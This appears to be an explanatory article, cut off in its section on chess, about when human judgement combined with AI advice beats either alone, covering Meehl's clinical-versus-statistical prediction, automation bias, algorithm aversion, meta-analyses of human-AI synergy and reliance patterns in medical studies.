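# Human judgement and AI in joint decisions: what each contributes and when the combination works

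## What people and AI each bring to a decision

In human-AI decision-making, a person and an AI system both contribute to a decision. For example, a radiologist might read a scan on which software has marked a suspicious patch, or a judge might decide on pretrial release with a computed risk score in the file. Usually the AI supplies a recommendation or a probability and the person makes the final choice. The AI can be very simple. Some of the oldest evidence concerns two-variable formulas that a clerk could work out by hand, while some of the newest concerns language models, which are AIs trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions and write in ordinary language. Across that range, people face much the same practical problem of deciding what to do with the AI's answer and their own opinion.

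Since at least the 1950s, psychologists and engineers have studied when a person and a machine together make better decisions than either would alone, and why they so often don't.

### What each side supplies

The most obvious advantage AI brings is that it can process many cases, variables or options at once. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, that human working memory holds about four chunks of information, which limits how many competing diagnoses a doctor can weigh under time pressure. Software can also go through a whole screening programme without tiring. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, AI support cut the work of reading mammograms by 44%, and detected cancers rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women.

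Memory here means recalling literature, records and past cases. A doctor who sees an unusual combination of symptoms may have read the one relevant case report fifteen years ago and forgotten it, while a system with access to the journals can find it in seconds. Simulation means computing what would follow from a choice. If a storm is due tomorrow, a dam operator can have a model calculate the river level downstream for each amount of water she might release tonight.

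People bring experience, which is what they have learned from doing the work and seeing the results. A mechanic, for example, recognises a failing bearing by its sound. They also bring contextual information, meaning relevant facts about the case that the AI does not have. An estate agent who has stood in the cellar knows that it smells of damp, which a database of floor areas and postcodes does not record. People also bring values. A singer with a throat tumour may accept a higher risk of its return to keep her voice, and data about recurrence cannot settle whether she should.

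### Dividing the work

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited an American report on air-traffic control that compared the abilities of people and machines. It listed people as better at improvising, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and storing information for long periods, and machines as better at speed, power, routine work, deduction and doing several things at once. Engineers still use this "Fitts list" to decide which jobs to automate, and de Winter and Dodou examine why it has lasted in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. The individual entries have lasted less well than the list itself. Machines are now plainly better than people at long-term storage, for example. The report's contributors expected such changes and warned that nobody could foresee what machines would later do.

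Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist, asked whether an expert who weighs the facts about a person in their head (clinical prediction) does better than a formula that combines them mechanically (statistical prediction). For his 1954 book he found about twenty studies that had compared the two, and by a later corrected count the formula did at least as well in all of them. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) covered 136 studies, on topics ranging from medical diagnosis to parole violation and bankruptcy. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the expert was more accurate in 8, and the two were about equally accurate in the other 64. A clear difference was one about as large as that between 50% and 60% of predictions being right.

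The experts did worse than the formulas even though they had more information in most of the studies and never had less. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted freshmen's grades after reading each student's personality and interest tests and eight-page personal record, and then interviewing the student. An equation with two variables, an aptitude score and the high-school record, was as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men. Extra information evidently helps little when people cannot weight it properly. Training and years of experience also made little or no difference to the experts' accuracy, so experience alone is a weak reason to keep a person in the decision.

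Meehl also supplied the best-known argument for the other side. Suppose a formula gives a 0.84 probability that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but the researcher then learns that he has broken his leg and is immobile in a hip cast. The researcher should abandon the 0.84, because the broken leg is decisive and the formula doesn't account for it. Broken legs are too rare for anyone to have included them. Such facts can still matter, because there may be many different ones, each rare, that together affect a sizeable share of cases.

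So people should override a formula, meaning reject its recommendation, when they see a broken leg. But Grove and Meehl used simple arithmetic to show why allowing this is dangerous. Suppose a formula gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no predictions right, and a person agrees with it on 90 of them. Their scores can differ only on the other ten. If the person is right on seven of those, the person's total rises to 84; if on three, it falls to 76. An expert whose overrides were right more often than wrong would therefore beat the formula overall. The studies show that experts generally don't, so their overrides tend to be mistakes.

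The hip cast is a misleading model because it is nearly certain both that the person has a cast and that it will keep them from going out. A parole board that sets aside a risk estimate because a prisoner seemed sincere can't be that sure he is sincere, or that sincerity makes him less likely to reoffend. Still, Grove and Meehl left open the possibility that some overrides help. In many disagreements, the expert may have no special fact and may simply weight the ordinary facts badly or inconsistently, and the harm from these cases could outweigh the benefit of a smaller number of good overrides. If so, the right advice would be to override seldom and only on clear evidence. In 1996, they knew of no study that had tested this.

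Grove and Meehl (1996) rejected the suggestion to simply "use both" expert judgement and a formula. If the formula predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school and the admissions committee predicts that he'll do badly, the school must still either admit or reject him. That is fair, but their tally compares experts with formulas, and it doesn't measure how well an expert decides after seeing the formula's prediction.

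J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who became one of the founders of interactive computing, was more hopeful about the partnership. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he reported that he had kept a record of his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, through tasks such as finding data, converting it and plotting graphs. Once he had a graph, he saw the answer in seconds. He proposed that computers take over this preparation and run the simulations, while people set the goals, frame the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. People would also handle very improbable situations, whose combined probability he thought "often much too large to neglect", which is similar to Meehl's point about rare facts. He conceded that machines would one day out-think people and end the partnership, which he guessed might last 10 years or 500.

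### Prediction and valuation

Licklider reserved several jobs for people, and choosing the criteria is the one that better prediction cannot replace. Grove and Meehl observed that any choice of action, including doing nothing, rests on a prediction about its results. The choice depends equally on how bad the possible mistakes would be, so a probability alone cannot determine what to do.

Let *p* be the probability that a patient has a disease. Treating a healthy patient is a false alarm, with cost *F*. Leaving a sick one untreated is a miss, with cost *M*. (Both costs are relative to having made the right choice.) Treatment then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and waiting has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Treatment is the better choice when the second figure is larger, which is to say when

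*p* / (1 − *p*) > *F* / *M*

The left side is the odds of disease. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, treatment is worthwhile only when the odds exceed 1 to 4, which makes the decision threshold a probability of 0.2. For example, if 100 patients each have a 25% chance of disease and a false alarm counts as one unit of harm, treating them all produces 75 units of harm on average, while treating none produces 25 misses, or 100 units. If each has a 15% chance, treating them all produces 85 units and treating none produces 60.

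A doctor who thinks missing a case is nine times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily should treat once the probability of disease reaches 0.1. Two doctors who weigh these mistakes differently can therefore accept the same forecast of 0.15, reason correctly, and make opposite decisions. An AI that outputs only "treat" or "don't treat" also has a threshold, whether or not anyone chose it carefully. Setting it at 0.5 amounts to counting the two mistakes as equally bad. When a doctor overrides the AI, she may be correcting its forecast or applying a different threshold, and a record of the final decision won't show which.

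### Better than whom?

Suppose that doctors working alone diagnose 70% of cases correctly, an AI alone gets 85%, and doctors with the AI get 80%. The doctors do better with the AI than without it, which is called human augmentation. Synergy, which many papers call complementarity, requires the person with AI to beat both the person alone and the AI alone, so here it would take a score above 85%. A hospital that only compared doctors with and without the software would correctly report an improvement but miss that the AI did better alone. Experiments have often found augmentation without synergy, and on average human-AI pairs do worse than the better of the two working alone.

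Whether synergy is possible depends on which cases each side gets wrong. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, give an example with 25 cases, of which the AI gets 13 wrong and the person 15. Both are wrong on five, so the person has the right answer to eight of the AI's 13 mistakes, and a team that always picked the better answer would make only five errors. The team in the example makes nine. It corrects three of the eight, solves three that neither member had solved alone, and gets two wrong that the AI had right. This is still synergy, because the team makes fewer errors than the AI alone, but it misses most of the possible gain.

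Hemmer and colleagues trace the differences between people and AI to unequal information and unequal capabilities, and ran an experiment on each. In the first, 101 participants estimated the prices of 15 American houses, then saw an AI's estimate and gave a final figure. The AI had the address, the size and the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, and its average error was $163,080. Participants with the same data had a final error of $160,095, which was no real improvement on the AI. Others also saw a photograph of the house, which the AI lacked. Their error was $200,510 when working alone, much worse than the AI's, but this contextual information helped them improve on the AI once they had seen its estimate, with a final error of $148,009.

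The second experiment used distorted pictures of everyday objects, which people alone misclassified about 30% of the time. The researchers trained two AIs and picked 15 images on which both had an error rate of 26.7% but made different mistakes. One AI tended to succeed where people struggled. People misclassified 14.6% of the images when working with this AI and 24.7% when working with the other. Because the researchers chose the images to create this contrast, the result shows how much non-overlapping errors can help, but not how common they are in practice.

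In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) raise three objections to synergy as a measure. It can be measured only after the true answers are known, so it can't help a person who has to decide now whether to follow the AI. It is also purely relative, so a bad doctor and a bad AI achieve it if they are slightly less bad together. Finally, it leaves out everything except accuracy, including fairness and the time and effort that the collaboration takes. These are good reasons to measure other things too, but the comparison with the AI alone is still necessary, because without it nobody can tell whether the person's part in the decision improved its accuracy.

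### Trusting the machine too much

Much of the early evidence on the mistakes people make with automated advice comes from aviation. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied what they called automation bias, the tendency to give automated recommendations more weight than they deserve. They distinguished errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't alert them, from errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction despite evidence against it.

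*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching gauges and a map for 100 events that required pressing a button. Half had a computer aid that announced the events and what to do about them. The researchers told this group that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. On six more events, the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions (65%), and only one student followed none.

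Blind faith does not explain this, because the students underestimated the aid's reliability. They put it at about 82%, when it was 94% for both alerts and instructions. They also had a demanding joystick task, and checking the gauges took attention. With the aid, they handled 88.67 of the 100 events correctly on average, against 83.68 for the students without it. But the aid alone was right on 88. The students got about five of those wrong and corrected between five and six of its twelve mistakes, so they did barely better than the aid. This is augmentation with almost no synergy, although the students could have corrected every one of the aid's mistakes by looking at a gauge or the map.

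Professional pilots did no better on one test. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other signs of fire that they could check. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, then wrote on a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that airline-type pilots were also likely to "remember" confirming signs that had not been there, so pilots' reports that they checked are weak evidence that they did.

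The obvious remedies only partly worked. In a study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, two-person crews made errors of commission and omission as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not omission, perhaps because a wrong instruction gives a person something to doubt. In Mosier and colleagues' study, pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but the experimenters' attempt to create that feeling had no significant effect.

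The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" why more automation could make the human part harder. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must also watch a system that rarely fails, which people do badly for long stretches, and take over when it does. Taking over requires more skill than normal operation because something unusual has happened, yet the operator has had little recent practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. A similar loss of skill may have occurred in colonoscopy. Sánchez reports a recent study in which doctors' detection of precancerous growths without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had begun to use AI routinely, though a simple before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes.

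### Trusting it too little

People also reject good advice from machines. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this algorithm aversion in a 2015 paper. Their participants had to choose whether to stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's, often their own, in tasks such as predicting how well business students would do. Some first watched the model at work and saw its errors. They became less willing to bet on it than people who had seen nothing, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. A mistake by the model cost it more confidence than a similar mistake cost a person. In later experiments the same researchers found that people used an imperfect model much more readily if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. (Automation neglect, the habit of giving an AI's prediction too little weight relative to one's own information, is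 a close relative that doesn't depend on having seen the AI fail.)

People have both followed machines that were plainly wrong and stopped using them over small mistakes, but under different conditions. Skitka's students were busy, and the aid was usually right. Dietvorst's participants only had to forecast, and they saw each forecast beside the true result. People's reliance on a system probably depends more on what they see of its record, and how much attention they can spare to check it, than on any general attitude to computers.

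### Questions for every case

Five questions apply to each case, from chess to research judgement.

1. Who has information that the other lacks? The person may have seen a photograph or a hip cast, and the AI may draw on thousands of earlier patients.
2. Do their errors coincide? Two partners who fail on the same cases can't correct each other, however good each may be.
3. Who decides? Usually the person has the last word, but a rule fixed in advance can send some cases to the AI, some to the person and some to both, an arrangement that researchers call delegation.
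4. Does anyone learn the outcome? People remember the overrides that worked. Grove and Meehl thought that a supervised clerk could keep the tally of hits and misses, and that a few hundred cases would be enough to judge a formula by. Some outcomes never come to light, however: a school does not find out how the applicants it rejected would have done.
5. Whose values count? The threshold may be the patient's, the doctor's, or that of an engineer who left a setting at 0.5.

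## What 106 pooled experiments found about human-AI teams

A test for synergy needs scores for people alone, for the AI alone and for the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, searched for experiments that had measured all three and found 106, in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Many experiments tried several versions of the AI or scored the results in several ways, so together they supplied 370 comparisons, or effect sizes. Some participants were doctors, and others were students or people paid to do small tasks online.

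One experiment might report accuracy and another an error rate, so the researchers converted every result to a common unit called Hedges' *g*:

*g* = *J* × (team's average score − baseline's average score) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary, and *J* is a number just below 1 that corrects for small samples. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means the team scored about 5 points higher than the baseline. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

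The teams did better on average than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). They did worse than whichever of the person and the AI did better alone in the same experiment, with a *g* of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). In the 10-point example, the average team is about 6 points above the people alone and 2 points below the better of the person and the AI. The AI usually helped people, but using only the stronger of the two would usually have produced a higher score.

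### When teams did better

The average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI at the task, the team outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. In one task, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In another, they classified pictures of birds. The AI again scored 73%, but people alone scored 81% and the team scored 90%.

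People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the pool, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at the task are bad at judging this too. That may be right, but simple arithmetic also favours people who are good at the task. If the person's errors and the AI's are unrelated, then out of 100 hotel reviews, only the AI would be right on about 33 and only the person on about 15. A person who sticks to their own view in a disagreement is therefore probably wrong, and needs real skill at picking the exceptions to avoid doing worse than the AI would alone. Out of 100 bird pictures, only the AI would be right on about 14 and only the person on about 22, so the person is more likely to be right when the two disagree.

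The results also depended on the kind of task. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, the teams did worse than the better of the human and the AI alone (*g* = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, they did better (*g* = 0.19). That gain could easily be chance, since there were only 34 effect sizes for creation and the confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48. But the difference between the two kinds of task is too large for chance to explain.

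Vaccaro and colleagues think that creation tasks are easier to divide. A person can have the idea for a picture and leave the AI to fill in the details. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each produced a complete answer, and somebody then had to choose between them. Only three of the 106 experiments tested delegation, in which each was assigned separate parts of the job in advance. Their average effect was positive (*g* = 0.22), but the confidence interval (−0.42 to 0.87) is too wide to support much of a conclusion.

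Much of the research in this field has studied having the AI explain its answers or display its confidence, but neither made a significant difference to how well the teams did. An explanation helps a person catch errors only if it is less convincing when the AI is wrong, which isn't guaranteed.

### Newer experiments with generative AI

The pooled results varied widely, and sampling error accounts for only about 2% of that variation, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular hospital or office. The pool also leaves out tasks that a person or an AI cannot do alone, where working together might help most. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals had favoured studies in which AI helped people, so the 0.64 may be somewhat too high. They found no such signs for synergy.

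The biggest limit is that the search ended in June 2023, before most experiments with language models had appeared. Results may also have been improving by then. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 no longer show an overall loss, though they don't show a gain either.

The same three researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. The teams again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35, with a confidence interval from −0.52 to −0.18). Excluding eight outlying experiments shrinks the loss to −0.20. So the improvement hinted at earlier did not appear in this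 set.

Only 54 experiments tested the AI alone, compared with the 451 used to calculate the augmentation figure. Most researchers still don't measure how well the AI performs alone, which is needed to tell whether the person added anything.

Teams that divided the work between the person and the AI showed more augmentation and more synergy. Explanations were also associated with more augmentation, unlike in 2024. The researchers treat these findings as hypotheses to test, because they checked many features without correcting for the number of checks, and experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction. A second AI from another company agreed with 90% of a sample of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions made after a full reading, and it found no wrong figures in the data from 30 papers. The human checks were similarly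 small. The pool includes only peer-reviewed papers, so the models it covers are older than those people now use.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) did find synergy, in data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone got 55.5% right, GPT-4o alone got 71%, and people working with GPT-4o did better than either. A much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, got only 39% alone, yet people did better with it than without it, even on questions it could not solve by itself.

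The same researchers then analysed a second set of experiments, in which 1,621 people either worked alone or saw the AI's answer and an explanation but could not reply. The advice helped people when the AI was right, but on every question the AI got wrong, people who had seen its advice did worse than people working alone.

The contrast suggests that conversation matters. A person who can ask a follow-up question, supply a missing step or challenge an answer may reach a solution that neither side had at the start, while someone who sees a fixed recommendation can only accept or reject it. But the two sets of experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of conversation. Both language models are also well behind today's best, and a person can add little to a model that gets nearly all such questions right.

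(Riedl and Weidmann use "synergy" for any gain that comes from the joint process, and they report it as an improvement over the person alone, of 24 percentage points with GPT-4o. In the terms used here that figure is augmentation. The comparison with GPT-4o alone is what shows synergy.)

### Eight ways a joint decision can go

Human-AI teams tend to perform worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, but averages don't show where the losses arise. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, offer a way to find them. They study decisions with two possible answers, in which a person makes a first judgement, sees the AI's advice and then makes a final decision. The first judgement, the advice and the final decision can each be right (1) or wrong (0), which gives eight reliance patterns. For example, 101 means that the person was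 right at first, the AI was wrong and the person kept their answer.

The table gives the counts for two of their seven medical studies. In one, radiologists judged knee MRI scans, and in the other, endoscopists diagnosed bowel growths from video clips.

| Pattern | What happened | Knee MRI | Bowel endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Both were wrong, and so was the decision | 82 | 1,126 |
| 001 | Both were wrong, but the person switched to the right answer | 1 | 245 |
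| 010 | The person was wrong and rejected good advice | 238 | 251 |
| 011 | The person was wrong and accepted good advice | 46 | 827 |
| 100 | The person was right but gave in to bad advice | 21 | 540 |
| 101 | The person was right and rejected bad advice | 202 | 954 |
| 110 | Both were right, but the person switched to the wrong answer | 11 | 173 |
| 111 | Both were right, and so was the decision | 947 | 6,464 |

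Comparing the team with the AI alone only requires the cases where the final decision and the AI's answer differ in correctness. The team gains on the AI in 101 and 001, and loses to it in 010 and 110:

team − AI = (101 + 001) − (010 + 110)

The comparison with the person's first judgement works the same way:

team − person = (011 + 001) − (100 + 110)

For the 1,548 knee decisions, the first sum is 203 − 249 = −46 and the second is 47 − 32 = +15. The radiologists made 15 more correct decisions with the AI than without it, but 46 fewer than the AI would have made alone, which is augmentation without synergy. For the 10,580 bowel decisions, both sums are positive (1,199 − 424 = +775 and 1,072 − 713 = +359), so this team achieved synergy.

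The formulas become simpler if people never change an answer that the AI agrees with, a condition that Campagner and colleagues call Agreement. Patterns 001 and 110 then disappear. The team beats the AI exactly when 101 is more common than 010, which means that the AI was wrong more often than right when the person's view prevailed. This is human correction. The team beats the person exactly when 011 is more common than 100, which means that the person was wrong more often than right when the AI's view prevailed. This is algorithmic correction. Campagner and colleagues conclude in their Theorem 1 that, given Agreement, a team achieves synergy if and only if it has both kinds of correction.

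This is a form of bookkeeping. It requires no assumptions about how people think or how the AI works, so it holds for any team that makes yes-or-no decisions. For the same reason, it can't predict which teams will succeed. Finding that out requires collecting and counting first judgements, advice, final decisions and correct answers.

Agreement often fails in practice, as the 245 and 173 cases in the bowel study show. Synergy still follows from the two kinds of correction if 001 is at least as common as 110, meaning that changing a shared answer does no net harm. If it does net harm, both kinds of correction have to be strong enough to outweigh that harm.

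### The dominance trap

Only three of the seven studies showed synergy. In the table below, "override" means that the person kept their first judgement against the AI's advice.

| Study | Person first | AI | Final decision | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
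| Inflamed tissue, endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Bowel growths, endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |

In the four studies without synergy, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and fewer than half of the clinicians' overrides were right. In the other three, the clinicians were at least as accurate as the AI, and most of their overrides were right. Algorithmic correction was present in all seven studies, but the four without synergy lacked human correction. Grove and Meehl had seen the same weakness in experts who depart from a formula.

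Campagner and colleagues use the term "dominance trap" for cases where an AI is clearly better than the people using it, the people fail to catch its errors, and the team performs worse than the AI alone. They suggest that people using a strong AI come to rely on it too much and so intervene less. They therefore recommend protecting the person's role in the decision, for instance by slowing people down or having them commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice.

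Deferring to wrong AI advice is a real risk, but the counts from the four failed studies don't fit that explanation. Clinicians who were right at first and then saw wrong advice kept their answer 85% to 91% of the time. The damage came from ignoring correct advice, which looks like automation neglect. Clinicians who were wrong at first kept their answer in 59% to 84% of cases when the AI was right.

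In the knee study, the radiologists were little better than chance at choosing when to override the AI. They disagreed with it 507 times and were initially right in 223 of those cases, or 44%. They overrode it in 440 of the 507 and were right in 46% of these overrides, compared with about 44% if they had chosen the 440 cases at random. The endoscopists in the bowel study chose much better. They were right in 58% of their disagreements with the AI but in 79% of their overrides, so they could evidently tell when the advice was bad.

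The right fix depends on whether people defer to the AI too much or override it too often. Asking people to commit to their own answer first is a sensible way to reduce deference, but all seven studies already did this, and it may have made the clinicians more attached to their first answers. When people override a better AI too often, encouraging them even more to think for themselves could make things worse. Learning how often their overrides turn out to be right would help them more.

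A team can succeed even when people don't use advice well in every respect. In the colitis study, clinicians who were wrong at first rejected correct advice 345 times and accepted it only 174 times. The team still achieved synergy because clinicians correctly overrode advice 494 times, which outweighed the incorrect rejections.

These seven studies are a small and uneven sample. In five of them the AI was simulated, so the researchers controlled where it made mistakes. The two studies with a real AI, on spinal X-rays and bowel growths, both showed synergy, which is encouraging, although the X-ray study used only 12 images.

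### Why confidence doesn't solve the problem

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proved that no rule such as following whichever party is more confident, or averaging their two probabilities, is safe. A team therefore can't safely rely on such a rule if people are bad at choosing between their own answer and the AI's.

The result applies to yes-or-no classifications in which every mistake counts the same and the rule for combining judgements uses only the parties' stated probabilities. It assumes that both parties are calibrated, which means that of all the cases to which a party gives a 70% chance, 70% turn out positive. The rule must meet a minimal standard, which is that the team never does worse than its *less* accurate member in any situation. The only rules that meet it always follow the same party, except when the other is completely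 certain.

In an invented example of the problem, a doctor and an AI assess the same 100 patients, and each gives every patient either an 80% or a 40% chance of being ill. Both give 80% to 60 patients and 40% to another 10, and all 70 are ill. They disagree about the remaining 30, who are all healthy. The doctor gives the higher figure for 15 of these and the AI for the other 15.

The doctor and the AI are both calibrated. The doctor gives 75 patients an 80% chance of being ill, and 60 of them are. The doctor gives the other 25 a 40% chance, and 10 of them are ill. The AI's figures are the same. If each calls a patient ill whenever the probability is above 50%, each is right about 75 of the 100 patients. If the team instead follows whichever is more confident, it calls all 30 disputed patients ill, because 80% is further from 50% than 40% is. It is then right about only 60 of the 100. Averaging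 the two estimates gives 60% for each disputed patient, so the team makes the same calls.

A rule that called every disputed patient healthy would do better and be right about 90 of them. But the team couldn't know this from the probabilities alone, because calibration describes how reliable each party is overall, not how reliable it is when the two disagree. To find the rule, the team would need a record of past cases showing both parties' predictions and the outcome.

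That is one of the ways around the theorem's limit that Peng and colleagues describe, and methods that learn which cases to pass to a person depend on it. Another is for the two parties to make independent errors, which allows juries and crowds to outperform their members, but we can't assume that a doctor and an AI do so. The exception for certainty also allows one party to make all the decisions while the other steps in only for obvious mistakes, like Meehl's researcher who has seen the hip cast. Under the theorem, though, even 99% confidence doesn't make stepping in safe in every situation.

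The theorem is about guarantees, so it doesn't mean that averaging usually fails. It also doesn't cover a person who sees the AI's figure and then looks at the patient again.

In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) measure how much human and AI errors overlap using the correlation between them, which is 1 when two equally accurate parties fail on exactly the same cases and 0 when their failures are unrelated. They argue that when this correlation is above some threshold, no rule that combines the parties' answers and confidence can beat the better party. They reason that when errors are highly correlated, the two parties disagree mostly on cases where both are close to guessing, so their confidence is little help in telling who is right.

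Their model assumes that each party receives a signal with bell-shaped noise, and it leaves out conversations that produce new answers. The direction of the result is believable, but the threshold is not yet usable. They say that two parties who are each 80% accurate need a correlation below 0.8 for combining to help. By their own account, the formula is exact only when accuracy is close to 50%, and at 80% it gives a threshold of 3.2, which no correlation can reach. Their data are more useful. Across 4,000 pairings of a person with an image-recognition model, combining answers raised accuracy by 4.2 percentage points in the pairs they classed as below the threshold and by a negligible 0.3 points in the rest.

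Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider someone who doesn't know how good the AI is. A scientist can easily ask a language model to predict the results of a hundred possible experiments, but she can check the predictions only by running the experiments. Byun and Wilder ask when she can be sure that using the AI's forecasts will work better than using her own alone, which would guarantee augmentation but not synergy.

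In their basic model, all errors follow a bell curve and she knows everything except how closely the AI's forecasts track the truth. Let δ be the weakest link between forecast and truth that she considers possible, measured as a covariance (how far two quantities move together). Let γ be the largest possible covariance between the AI's errors and her own, and let *n* be the share of the variation in her own forecasts that is noise. She can guarantee a smaller average squared error exactly when

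γ < δ × *n*

If the AI tends to err in the opposite direction from her, γ is negative and the condition always holds, as long as the AI's forecasts have some positive link with the truth. If they tend to err in the same direction, the condition holds only if the AI is good enough or her own forecasts are bad enough. With δ at 0.5 and *n* at 0.4, for example, γ must be below 0.2. The difficulty comes from her uncertainty about how good the AI is, because someone who knew this exactly could benefit from almost any new information in its forecasts.

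Byun and Wilder then compared forecasts by people and by GPT-5. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.963 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.216 on predictions of the results of 43 social science survey experiments. Byun and Wilder also tried prompts that told the model to reason differently from people or to look for what others might have missed, but the correlation turned negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task.

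The figure of 0.963 probably exaggerates how alike the reasoning was. If two forecasters each give an event a 50% chance for different reasons and it happens, both are off by the same amount in the same direction. Chance in the outcome therefore makes their errors look shared. The correlation for the survey experiments is probably a better guide, and it suggests that people and language models have somewhat different information.

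### Is synergy the right test?

Because teams so rarely achieve synergy, some researchers doubt that it is the right standard. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that augmentation is the better measure where law, ethics or safety rules out leaving the decision to an AI. If a court may not let software decide on bail, for example, using the software alone is not an option. They also point out that average accuracy can mislead when a few errors are far worse than the rest. It may be worth involving a doctor who slightly lowers average accuracy but prevents a rare disaster.

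Ferrario and colleagues, whose objections to synergy as a measure came up earlier, would still use it as evidence. They start from reliabilism, a theory of knowledge which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. A patient who receives a diagnosis from a doctor and an AI can't check it, but she can reasonably accept it if that way of working is reliable. A record of synergy on past cases is one sign that it is. Other signs include tests at other hospitals, staff who know how the system fails, and someone who tracks errors after each software update.

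On this view, synergy is neither necessary nor sufficient for a team to be reliable. If an AI never made a mistake, no team could beat it, yet a doctor who always followed it would be perfectly reliable. Synergy isn't sufficient because two bad partners can achieve it too. Ferrario and colleagues also want researchers to report what it takes to achieve each gain.

This is a good answer for the patient deciding whether to accept the diagnosis. But to decide whether to involve the doctor at all, the hospital still has to compare the team with the AI alone. In the example of the perfect AI, the team is reliable even though the doctor adds nothing to its accuracy.

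Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, keep synergy as the goal and ask how to organise a team to achieve it. They build their framework on reasoning, memory and attention. They advise defining the goals and limits first, dividing the roles, directing people's attention and having them question the AI's output, maintaining shared stores of knowledge, and continuing to train and evaluate the team. They also stress human values, accountability and fairness, which an accuracy score leaves out. Ferrario and colleagues object that the framework is too general to act on and that the evidence behind it is still limited and mixed. However, the pooled experiments provide some support for dividing the roles.

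The usual test compares the team with the person or the AI, whichever is better on average. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proposes a harder test that compares the team with the better of the two answers on each case. A team that only ever chooses between the person's answer and the AI's can't pass, since even perfect choices would just equal the benchmark. The bowel endoscopists achieved synergy by the usual test but clearly fail this one, because at least one party was right in 87% of their cases and their final decisions were right in 80%.

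This standard is too strict to use as a pass mark, because nobody knows in advance which answer is better. It is more useful for measuring how much a team could still improve. The AI was right in 1,078 of the cases that the endoscopists first got wrong, and working with it gained them 359 correct decisions, a third of the possible gain.

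## Chess players and engines

Chess lacks most of the difficulties that complicate other joint decisions. Everything relevant to a position is on the board, so the player and the engine (a program that chooses chess moves) have the same information. The rules fix the goal, and every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. A stronger engine can check each move afterwards. A person who improves on an engine usually has to do so by judging the same information better.

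Partnerships between chess players and engines are famous, but there is less research on them than one might expect. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, classified 84 recent lines of chess research and found only seven that evaluated how well people and AI complement each other. Much of the evidence comes from tournaments, which were not designed as experiments.

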